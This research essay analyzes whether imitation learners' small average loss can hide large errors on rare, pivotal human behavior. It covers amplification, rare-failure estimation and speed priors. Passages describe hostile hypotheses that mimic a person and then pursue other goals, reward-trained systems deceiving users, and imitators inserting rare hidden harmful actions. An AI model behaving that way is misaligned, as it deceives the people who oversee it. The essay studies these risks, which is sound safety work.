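# Do small errors in imitating a person concentrate on rare, consequential behavior?

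## Imitating a person by prediction, and what the question asks

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the imitator, learns to act like a person, called the demonstrator. The imitator learns from a record of the situations the demonstrator faced and what the demonstrator did in each. In the most common method, behavior cloning, the imitator learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. When it has to act on its own, it does what it predicts the demonstrator would do.

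Psychologists build imitators to study how people decide. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building very capable systems out of many imitated people, on the theory that an imitated person would be about as trustworthy as the real one. For that to be true, the imitation must be accurate at the few steps that determine the outcome. An imitator may do well on thousands of routine steps and still get those few wrong, and its average score might hardly show it.

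### Prediction and log loss

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard formal picture. At each step the demonstrator sees a situation *x* and chooses an action *a* according to a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action. The policy can be any such rule, good or bad. The learner gets recorded sequences of situations and actions and searches a set of candidate policies for one that fits them. Most of the theory assumes realizability, meaning that the candidates include a correct model of the demonstrator, which is a large assumption when the demonstrator is human.

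The usual measure of fit is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what the person did. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The loss is one bit for an action to which the imitator gave probability 1/2, three bits for probability 1/8, and zero for probability 1.

Suppose a clerk approves 90% of insurance claims of one kind and refers the other 10% to a supervisor, and nothing in the file shows which ones she will refer. The imitator has learned to approve 99% and refer 1%.

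| Action | Clerk's probability | Imitator's probability | Imitator's loss (bits) | Perfect model's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.152 |
| Refer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 6.644 | 3.322 |
| Average over the clerk's choices | | | 0.677 | 0.469 |

The difference between the two averages, 0.208 bits, is the excess loss, the part that a perfect model of the clerk would not suffer. Its expected value has a name of its own, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from person to imitator. With *p* for the person's probabilities and *q* for the imitator's, it is

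D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree exactly.

On nine out of ten claims, the imitator scores better than the perfect model because it assigned a higher probability to the approval that came. The whole penalty for its mistake comes from the tenth. Anyone who checked a handful of files could easily conclude that the imitator was excellent, although it has dropped nine tenths of the clerk's referrals. This is missing behavior, which the person does occasionally and the imitator does too seldom or never. Added behavior is something the imitator does occasionally and the person would not do.

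### Why a perfect model still has loss

The perfect model in the table still has a loss of 0.469 bits per claim. This is the entropy of the clerk's choice given the file, and training can't remove it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes this minimum loss to relevant information that is missing from the input. The clerk may have taken a phone call that the file doesn't record, or her choices may simply vary.

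People vary a good deal in how they answer the same questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that 200 people who answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, repeated 80% of their answers to a general social survey, 58% of their answers to a personality questionnaire and 53% of their choices in five economic games. Simulations of the same people, built from interviews with them and run twice on a language model, repeated 96%, 92% and 89% respectively. Some of the human inconsistency may reflect real changes over the two weeks, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. Still, simulations that are so much more consistent than the people they imitate probably leave out some of what those people would occasionally do.

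The floor makes a reported loss hard to interpret. The largest published effort of this kind is Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The loss counted only the participants' responses. On people the model had not seen, it averaged 0.44, against 0.58 for the same language model without the extra training. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they equal about 0.63 and 0.84 bits. The floor is the same for both models, so the whole improvement of 0.2 bits comes from lower excess loss. But we can't tell from this figure alone how much of the remaining 0.63 bits is excess and how much is human variability. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) separates the two by fitting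 a curve to the losses of ever larger training runs and taking the level at which it flattens as an estimate of the floor. This method estimates the floor for the average loss, but not for one particular kind of decision that comes up twice in the data.

Predicting a specific individual is harder than predicting people in general. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) followed 591 participants through several tasks each, for a total of 261,551 decisions, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's behavior in another. When the evidence came from a different category of task, the average loss ranged from 0.72 for choices involving risk or delay to 1.16 for social decisions, such as how to divide money. The lowest achievable loss may also differ between these categories, so the higher figure doesn't establish that the model imitates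 people worse in social settings.

Accuracy, the share of actions predicted correctly, is easier to grasp, and current figures are modest. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report a mean accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains for their model Chiron, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose language models. Imitations that start from a long record of one person do better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the baseline imitations in a dataset with over 500 responses per person reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. The same imitations reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects tested. Imitations can therefore come fairly close to the human benchmark on average and still fail in specific ways, though this result doesn't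 show that the failures occurred at rare or important decisions.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

An imitator of one person can run faster than the person and in many copies, but a single copy should not be expected to solve problems the person could not. One way around this limit is amplification, in which many copies of a weaker agent each do a small part of the work of answering a hard question.

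Suppose a person is asked which of two flats is cheaper over five years. Flat A costs €900 a month and is within walking distance of work. Flat B costs €800 a month but requires a bus. She asks one copy of herself for the total rent of A, another for the total rent of B, and a third for the cost of the bus. The third copy asks two further copies for the fare (€3.75) and the number of journeys in a month (40). It uses their answers to work out that the bus costs €150 a month, or €9,000 over five years, and reports this to her. She adds the bus to B's rent, gets €57,000 for B against €54,000 for A, and answers "A".

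Distillation makes this practical by training one fast model to imitate the output of the slow amplified system. The model then gives the answer "A" directly, without assembling the team. It can serve as the copies in the next round, where the person and her improved helpers can handle somewhat harder questions.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this loop into a training method. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current agent, and the system records all her subquestions and answers. A second model, the "human predictor", learns to imitate those decisions. It then takes the person's place and produces large numbers of answered questions, and the agent learns to predict the answers. If all goes well, the agent eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. With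 three helpers per person and four levels of delegation, the team has 121 members.

Their experiments tested part of this plan. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the method learned nearly as quickly as training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But every experiment used a short hand-written program in place of the person. The results suggest that the loop can be stable when the demonstrator is simple and perfectly regular, but they don't show how well a predictor of an actual person would work.

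The scheme's ideal is HCH, Christiano's recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a tree in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of the same person, who may consult further copies, and so on without limit. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model, and says the process would settle at HCH.

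One reason to make an imitated person the unit is that the alternatives looked worse. Training a system by reward requires a written measure of success, and for a task like setting economic policy, any such measure is a stand-in for what people want. A system that optimizes the stand-in hard enough may get a high score by deceiving its users. A person can judge answers without such a measure. The other reason, which Hubinger gives, is that in a tree made only of humans, all the pressure toward some outcome comes from people one can choose and instruct. He grants that these people might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

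However, the argument concerns a tree of *people*, and anyone could build only a tree of imitators. Hubinger notes that training reaches HCH only if the predictor is perfect on all possible inputs, which would take unlimited data, model size and training time. Any other predictor has some excess loss, and the safety of the scheme depends on where in the person's behavior that excess falls.

A runtime penalty, meaning any rule that makes a learner prefer models needing less computation, is also relevant to where imitation errors fall. Some alignment researchers have proposed such penalties to stop a learner from settling on a hostile hypothesis, a model that predicts the person well for a while and then departs from her to pursue some other goal. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) studies a formal version of this preference.

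### Four questions in one

A behavior is *rare* if it makes up a small fraction of the demonstrator's steps, either because the situation seldom arises or because the person seldom responds to it in that way. A behavior is *consequential* if it occurs at a pivotal step, where a different action would greatly change the final outcome. In the example of the flats, counting the bus journeys is a pivotal step. A copy that counted working days instead of journeys would report 20, which would put flat B at €52,500 and reverse the answer at the top.

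How rare a behavior is and how consequential it is are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. If a woman ends one email in five hundred with "Cheers" instead of "Regards", an imitator that never does so misses nothing important. A pilot lowers the landing gear before every landing, and omitting this routine step once may wreck the aircraft.

Errors *concentrate* on a class of steps if that class's share of the excess loss is larger than its share of the steps. If pivotal steps are 1% of all steps and account for 30% of the excess loss, the errors concentrate there thirtyfold. If they account for 1%, there is no concentration, but the errors can still do harm because some of them fall on pivotal steps. Loss in bits can also understate a change in behavior. The clerk's imitator missed most of her referrals, yet its excess loss was only a fifth of a bit per claim. If such claims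 were one step in a thousand, they would add only 0.0002 bits to the average loss over all her work. It is therefore useful to also measure what fraction of the behavior the imitator fails to reproduce.

With these meanings the question comes apart into four, and an answer to one of them does not settle the rest.

1. Does a low average loss rule out large errors at rare steps? This is a matter of mathematics, and the answer holds for any imitator, however it came about.

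2. Does a runtime penalty push errors there? A low average may permit such errors without anything making them likely. A preference for cheap models could be what makes them likely, if the person's rare behavior is also the part that takes the most computation to predict. Scarce data or a wrong goal inside the imitator could produce a similar pattern for different reasons.

3. Are the rare steps the ones that matter? If most of what an imitator gets wrong resembles the email sign-off, even a strong concentration of errors on rare behavior would do little damage.

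4. What happens when many steps are chained? In a tree of 121 imitated people a fault that is negligible in one conversation has 121 chances to appear. The copies also share a single imitator, so a systematic error, one that recurs whenever the same kind of input recurs, can strike in many branches at once, and asking several copies and taking a vote does not remove it.

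## How much deviation a small average loss allows

A low average loss limits how far an imitator can depart from the demonstrator at any one kind of step, but the limit is loose when the steps are rare. To see how loose, sort the demonstrator's steps into kinds of situation. Let *f* be the fraction of steps that belong to one kind, and *d* the imitator's expected excess loss on those steps. That kind adds *f* × *d* to the average, so

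average excess loss = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Since no *d* is negative, good imitation in one place never cancels bad imitation in another, and *d* can be at most the average divided by *f*. The average doesn't limit *d* in any other way.

Suppose the average excess loss is 0.001 bits per step. One imitator might have an excess of 0.001 bits at every step. Where the person chooses evenly between two actions, this imitator would choose one of them about 51.9% of the time. A second imitator might match the person exactly at 9,999 steps out of 10,000 and have an excess of 10 bits at the remaining one. If the person always takes a certain action there, the imitator takes it about once in a thousand times. The first imitator shifts more choices overall, nearly 2% of them compared with 0.01%. Whether the second is worse depends on how much that one step matters.

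The table shows how quickly the protection disappears when the average excess loss is 0.001 bits.

| How common the situation is | Largest possible excess loss there (bits) | Lowest probability the imitator could give to an action the person always takes |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.001 | 0.9993 |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1 step in 100,000 | 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ |

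To guarantee at least a 50% chance of the right action in a situation that comes up once in a million steps, the average excess loss would have to be no more than a millionth of a bit. Training on human choices improved Centaur by about 0.2 bits per response, which is 200,000 times as much.

Statisticians grade forecasts of extreme events with proper scoring rules, such as log loss, which reward a forecaster, on average, for reporting what she really believes. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that these rules can't distinguish forecasts by their tail behavior, that is, by how fast the stated probability falls as the event becomes more extreme. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result. These theorems concern numerical quantities such as wind speed, not a person's choice among actions, but the problem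 is similar because changing a forecast only where events are very improbable hardly changes its expected score.

### Missing and added behavior

The bound above treats all errors alike. Log loss does not, and the difference appears as soon as there are only two outcomes, acting and not acting. If the person acts with probability *p* and the imitator with probability *q*, the excess loss per step is

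D = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)].

If a person acts once in 10,000 steps and an imitator acts once in a million, the first term is 0.0001 × log₂ 100, or about 0.00066 bits. The second is about −0.00014, because the imitator gives slightly more probability to not acting than the person does. The sum is about 0.0005 bits per step. The imitator acts 99% less often than the person, but the resulting increase in loss would be hard to detect in any published loss figure.

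Added behavior can be cheaper still.

| | Person acts | Imitator acts | Excess loss per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly missing | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00052 |
| The same rates exchanged | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00014 |
| Purely added | never | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000014 |
| Wholly missing | 1 in 10,000 | never | infinite |

The mostly missing behavior adds about 360 times as much to the average loss as the purely added behavior. Much of that gap comes from the size of the errors, since the imitator drops 99 actions per million steps in the first row and adds only one in the third. Swapping the person's and the imitator's rates in the first row cuts the loss to about a quarter. At these rates, then, the direction of the error accounts for a factor of about four, which grows without limit as the smaller rate approaches zero.

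The asymmetry exists because log loss depends only on the probability the imitator gave to what the person did. When the person performs a rare action that the imitator had nearly ruled out, the loss at that step is large. Any probability the imitator gives to something the person never does raises the loss only by lowering the probability of the person's actual choices, by a millionth at each step. An average excess of 0.001 bits allows an imitator to do something the person would never do about once every 1,440 steps.

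Despite the infinite entry, log loss does little to stop an imitator from losing a rare behavior. If the imitator gives probability zero to an action the person takes, no amount of good prediction elsewhere can make the average finite. But the imitator can avoid the infinity by giving the action a tiny probability, and language models already give every possible next word some probability. Each further tenfold cut in the imitator's rate then adds only 0.00033 bits in this example. An imitator that takes the action once in a billion steps has lost the behavior for all practical purposes, but its excess loss is about 0.0015 bits.

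The person's own variability also adds noise to any test. If the loss at single steps has a standard deviation of one bit, the average over a million independent steps has a standard error of 0.001 bits. That is about twice the increase in loss from the mostly missing behavior and 700 times the increase from the purely added one. Scoring a perfect model of the person on the same steps would remove most of this noise, but such a model would make the imitator unnecessary.

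### How many tests reveal a rare error

One can also look for the errors directly instead of relying on the average. If an error occurs with probability *f* at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of seeing none in *n* steps is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. A 95% chance of finding an error therefore requires about 30,000 steps if its rate is one in 10,000, and about 3 million if its rate is one in a million. A test that finds no errors in 10,000 steps shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The essay *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, points out that such a test can't distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion.

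These numbers are optimistic. They are enough to see an error once, but measuring its rate to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred occurrences, or 100/*f* steps. They also hold only if the tester recognizes the error. For added behavior, the tester has to run the imitator and examine what it does, because the person's record contains no examples. For missing behavior, the tester has to know that the person does the thing at all, which may require watching the person for 30,000 steps.

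A chat model can give few harmful answers when tested once per request and still have some chance of giving one to most of the requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. When each model gave its single most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. After 10,000 randomly drawn answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. These models don't imitate a particular person, so the figures don't measure how often imitators err.

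### Estimating failures without waiting for them

It may be possible to estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to find by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. Given a model and a precisely specified distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property. For an imitator of the insurance clerk, the property might be "approves a claim that has no signature".

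Wu and Hilton studied how often a given word fragment would be the top choice of small language models with up to four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then compared two ways of estimating these probabilities with much less computation, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then gives them less weight to compensate. If it draws an input a thousand times as often as the input would naturally occur, each hit counts for a thousandth. Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the numbers inside the network, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare output.

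That ranking now looks fragile. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of likelier ones, as a one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages that each succeed one time in ten. It did best on two of the three models and tied on the third when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. An extrapolation method that tends to guess too high did better when the scoring penalized underestimates far more, which is probably the relevant comparison for someone checking an imitator for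 disasters.

Larger models and whole answers are harder because the number of possible answers is enormous. Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They could estimate harmful-answer rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by sampling the original model repeatedly. The method works only if the altered version gives some probability to everything the original might do. Similarly, log loss stays finite only if the model gives some probability to everything the person might do.

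In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior, which can be above zero even if the behavior has never appeared. The highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. After a suitable transformation, this growth is close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

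The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the worst cases continue the trend of the bad ones. The second assumption seems reasonable for an imitator that gradually becomes less reliable as situations get stranger. It would fail for an imitator that is flawless except on one exact input, because the exception could not be predicted from the ten highest values.

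### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since turned to a more ambitious approach. Its researchers want to calculate the probability of a failure from the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, without assuming that the outputs they observed are typical of the rest. ARC's *Competing with sampling* presents the conjecture behind this approach, called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any type of network, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

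The best result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the known distribution of inputs and tracks its average, its spread and some finer features of its shape through the network, layer by layer. In a test on networks with four hidden layers, the calculation used about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. Sampling that many times is worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below one in 5,695. The calculation had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, about one in 570,000.

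A trained imitator is a much harder case, because training puts structure into the weights that a random network lacks. ARC plans to track that structure as it forms, use it to correct the estimate, and then train the model to make the estimated probability of catastrophe small. ARC acknowledges that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models", and that its published methods break down as networks get deeper. So in 2026 it ran a contest with AIcrowd to find better estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers.

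*Low Probability Estimation* expresses doubt that the plan can work on real inputs. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt has three unusual properties at once, and each property appeared in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure rate is 8 in a trillion. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 2 in 10,000, and the weights may contain no information about which is true. ARC answers that one can safely learn about the world from samples, because nothing has optimized the world to look good to its observers. That seems right, but relying on samples brings back the 3/*f* problem for any rare combination of circumstances.

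A more basic limit for imitation is that all of these methods estimate how often the *model* does something. How often the person does it still has to be estimated by ordinary observation, because nobody can steer her toward a rare choice and correct for it afterwards, or calculate her behavior from weights. The methods therefore work best for behavior that the model adds and the person would plainly never show. They help much less with something she does once in 10,000 steps and has never mentioned.

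### Which distance makes an imitation "near"

The difference between missing and added behavior matters for a dispute about amplification. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. It would also avoid a problem he expects in systems trained by reward. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but very hard to check that it does nothing else, such as sending hidden radio signals by manipulating the computer's memory. An exact copy of a person who wouldn't write a program with hidden behavior wouldn't write one either. Yudkowsky then asked how quickly this guarantee weakens once the copy is inexact, and what measure of distance should be used to judge whether an imperfect copy is close to the person.

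He considered three answers. A copy that behaves exactly like the person "but 5 IQ points dumber" would keep most of the guarantee, if this were known to be the only difference. A copy whose outputs are numerically close to the person's could lose the guarantee quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot with a small change in the right place. A copy that a human inspector can't tell from the person would offer no protection against anything the inspector can't detect.

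Log loss is another possible measure of closeness, but it can rank these copies in the wrong order. Suppose one step in a hundred is hard, and the slightly duller copy gives the person's answer there only half the time. Its average excess loss is 0.01 bits. Another copy is perfect except that once in a million steps it inserts a harmful action the person would never take. Its excess loss is 0.0000014 bits, so by this measure it is about 7,000 times closer to the person. Yudkowsky would clearly prefer the duller copy. He recognized that an imitator can give probability to corrupted messages only by taking it from genuine ones, and worked through an example with a quadrillion messages, but the resulting increase in loss can be extremely small.

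In replies published with the post, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he thought it implausible and said his approach did not rely on it. He expected imperfect imitators to make mistakes everywhere and wanted a design in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". He relied on two other components for safety. One was a smarter overseer with some view of the imitator's internal workings, which would check whether an action had harmful side effects. The other was a set of techniques for finding situations in which the imitator would behave badly, or for showing that there are none. He wrote that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

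The two men agreed that closeness to a person is not enough, but disagreed about how hard it would be to supply the rest. ARC is now attempting something close to Christiano's second component, and he is a senior author on its 2026 paper on random networks. The results so far don't settle the disagreement because they are still far from covering trained models.

### Weighting the loss by stakes

A natural fix is to weight errors by how much they matter. Each kind of situation gets a weight *s* for its stakes, and an imitator's score is the sum of *f* × *s* × *d* instead of *f* × *d*. The two imitators described earlier both have an average excess loss of 0.001 bits. If the situation that occurs once in 10,000 steps has a weight of 1,000 and all others have a weight of 1, the imitator with evenly spread errors scores 0.0011 and the one with concentrated errors scores 1, about 900 times worse.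 A perfect model of the person would still get the best possible score of zero, so the weights don't reward distorting her behavior.

Weighting situations works less well when a harmful addition could come at any step, because every step then has high stakes. It makes more sense in that case to assign costs to actions. If each mistake by the duller copy costs €10 and the other copy's rare insertion costs €10 million, the average cost per step is €0.05 for the duller copy and €10 for the other. The duller copy's average cost is 200 times lower, although its log loss is worse.

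However, someone has to supply the weights, and rarity can't replace them. Parulekar and Liu's score includes an optional extra weight for rare events. This is useful when rare events are dangerous, but it would weigh an equally rare email sign-off just as heavily. The demonstrator can't always supply the weights either. A person who counts bus journeys for someone else's comparison of two flats may not know that her answer decides which flat is chosen. Low-probability estimation has the same gap, since it assumes a detector that can identify catastrophic outputs. ARC's overview of its research describes what to count as good or bad behavior as the most neglected part of the program.

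Even if the weights were known, data on rare situations would still be scarce. A test of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no example of a situation that occurs once in 10,000 steps, and its weighted score would then miss any errors there. Training on samples has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues note that a very damaging event may never occur in training, in which case the model does not account for it. Weighting helps most where people already know which situations are dangerous and can deliberately collect extra examples of them.

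This arithmetic shows what errors a small average loss allows, but it gives no reason to expect concentrated errors rather than evenly spread ones. Which kind a learner makes depends on its data and on the kinds of model it tends to learn.

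## What a runtime penalty leaves out

A learner that favors models that need less computation will drop part of what a person does whenever the computation saved outweighs the accuracy lost. Whether it drops rare behavior first depends on how it penalizes computation. Alignment researchers use "speed prior" for several kinds of penalty, which differ greatly in what they remove.

### Two speed priors

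A prior is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. In the theory of universal prediction, the hypotheses are all the programs that some fixed computer can run. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of *L* bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A program's running time does not affect its weight. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever produce its output.

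*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2000) proposed a prior that also accounts for running time. Schmidhuber was thinking about physics, and reasoned that if a "Great Programmer" with limited resources were computing every possible universe, the probability of anything should be inversely proportional to the computation it requires. His definition uses a procedure that runs all programs side by side, in phases. In phase *i*, a program of *L* bits gets 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps, so in phase 20 a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. A program gets more weight if it completes its output in an earlier phase.

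A program that needs *t* steps completes its output in about phase *L* + log₂ *t*. Filan, Hutter and Leike, in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, use this fact to rewrite Schmidhuber's prior in a simpler form, which is correct up to a constant factor. They then propose a variant that counts the program's length once instead of twice:

Schmidhuber's speed prior: weight = 2⁻²ᴸ / *t*

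Variant of Filan, Hutter and Leike: weight = 2⁻ᴸ / *t*

Under the variant, a program's penalty is *L* + log₂ *t* bits. Doubling the running time adds one bit, the same as making the program one bit longer.

### What the loss bound guarantees

Filan, Hutter and Leike proved that a predictor using their variant eventually does nearly as well as one that knows the source of the data. Suppose the informed predictor expects to make *M* wrong guesses in *n* steps. Then

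extra wrong guesses ≤ 2*D* + 2√(*MD*), where *D* grows no faster than a constant times log *n*.

Here *D* is the expected total excess loss over all *n* steps, in natural-log units. The theorem assumes realizability with a time limit. The source must be estimable in polynomial time, meaning some program can compute the probability of any history to within a constant factor, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the history's length. A person whose simulation needed at most a year of computing per answer would still meet this requirement, because a year is a constant.

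The bound limits how many times the predictor can miss a rare behavior. If each miss costs 5 bits, the predictor can miss at most *D*/5 times, with *D* converted to bits. If *D* were 10 × log₂ *n* bits after *n* steps, that would allow about 40 misses in the first million steps and 60 in the first billion. All of these misses could fall on one behavior. If the person does it once in 10,000 steps, the predictor could miss about 40% of the first hundred occurrences but no more than about 0.06% of the first hundred thousand.

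The constant *D* depends on the source and could be enormous for an actual person, since the proof shows that it may include the whole length of the person's description. If that description took a billion bits, the theorem would allow up to 200 million misses of 5 bits each.

Schmidhuber's original prior also handles the variation in people's choices poorly. A program that outputs a particular run of random choices has to contain those choices, and the original prior penalizes them twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike could therefore only derive a bound that allows an excess loss as large as the source's entropy. For the insurance clerk, this is 0.469 bits per claim, more than double her imitator's excess loss. They suspect that the original prior has no good bound for random sources. Schmidhuber might not have considered this a problem, since he expected even neutron decay to follow a short and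 fast algorithm.

Neither prior is practical. Computing the variant takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the data. Any real learner is at best an approximation, and an approximation that is good on average can still be bad for a particular source. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves this for the Solomonoff prior. If an approximation has an average gap of η from the ideal predictor, its total squared error can be of order η/*w* on infinitely many sources, where *w* is the prior weight of the source. For a gap of 0.001 and a 20-bit source, which has a weight of about one in a million, the error can be of order 1,000. The proof changes the predictions only after histories that are very improbable under the prior as a whole but certain under one source. One person's detailed record could easily be such a history.

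### A person who sometimes stops to think

The following original calculation uses made-up numbers to illustrate which behavior a runtime penalty removes when a learner has to choose between a complete model of the person and one that runs faster.

Suppose a person gives a million answers. One unit of computation is enough to predict 999,900 of them as well as possible. The other 100, spread evenly through the record, involve deliberation that takes a million units per answer to reproduce. A full model does all of this computation. A shortcut model uses one unit on every answer and has an excess loss of 5 bits on each of the 100 hard ones, as it would if it gave probability 1/32 to an answer she was certain to give. Its excess loss averages 0.0005 bits per answer, about the same as for the mostly missing behavior that was hard to detect.

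| Penalty | What the shortcut saves | What the shortcut loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of total running time | 6.7 bits in all | 500 bits in all | Deliberation kept |
| Price of 1 millionth of a bit per unit | 1 bit per hard answer | 5 bits per hard answer | Deliberation kept |
| Price of 10 millionths of a bit per unit | 10 bits per hard answer | 5 bits per hard answer | Deliberation lost |
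| Cap of 100,000 units per answer | The full model is not allowed | 5 bits per hard answer | Deliberation lost |

The first row is the penalty in both speed priors. The full model uses about 101 million units and the shortcut one million, so the shortcut gains log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. It loses 5 bits on each hard answer, so it is still ahead after the first but permanently behind after the second. Even if the hard answers came one after another at the start of the record, the shortcut's gain couldn't exceed 20 bits, which four hard answers would cancel. If deliberation took a thousand times as many units, the gain would increase by only 10 bits.

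A logarithmic penalty is this lenient because each additional unit of computation adds less to it than the one before. When the model has already used *t* units, the next adds about 1.44/*t* bits. By the end of the record, each additional unit adds about 14 billionths of a bit to the full model's penalty.

A fixed penalty per unit of computation removes behavior that recovers few bits per unit, whether that behavior is common or rare. Deliberation on a hard answer takes a million units and recovers 5 bits, so it survives only if the penalty is below 5 millionths of a bit per unit. The number of hard answers does not affect this threshold, because ten times as many would multiply both the penalty avoided by dropping deliberation and the bits lost by ten. A behavior that occurs once in a million answers, takes 10 units to predict and recovers 5 bits would survive any penalty up to half a bit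 per unit. Deliberation on every second answer would disappear at a penalty above 2 millionths of a bit per unit if it took a million units and recovered only 2 bits each time.

A runtime penalty may also remove only part of the deliberation. Suppose a tenth of the computation recovers 4 of the 5 bits. If the penalty is 10 millionths of a bit per unit, that tenth adds a penalty of one bit and is worth keeping, while the remaining 900,000 units add a penalty of 9 bits and recover only one. The resulting imitator would deliberate hastily and give the person's answer about half the time. An inspector might easily mistake this for normal variation.

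A hard cap on computation excludes the correct model from the candidates, so realizability fails and no amount of data restores the missing deliberation. A cap on the *average* computation is less restrictive. At an average of 51 units per answer, the imitator could deliberate on 50 of the 100 hard answers, and it would do best to choose the ones where deliberation recovers the most bits.

### Length penalties in reasoning models

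Developers already penalize computation when they train language models that reason in writing before they answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a correct answer of *n* tokens (words or fragments of words) earns a reward of 1 − γ*n*, where γ is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 60% of the time with 10,000 tokens and 10% of the time with 500. The long attempt has the higher expected reward if γ is below about 0.000084. As in the worked example, how often such problems come up doesn't affect which attempt earns more.

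*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding this penalty often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, tried to fix this by penalizing tokens more on problems the model usually solves and less on those it usually fails. Average token use fell by half without a significant drop in performance, and the trained model did better on the hardest problems than models trained with a uniform penalty or a fixed budget. This would be expected if a uniform penalty reduces useful deliberation.

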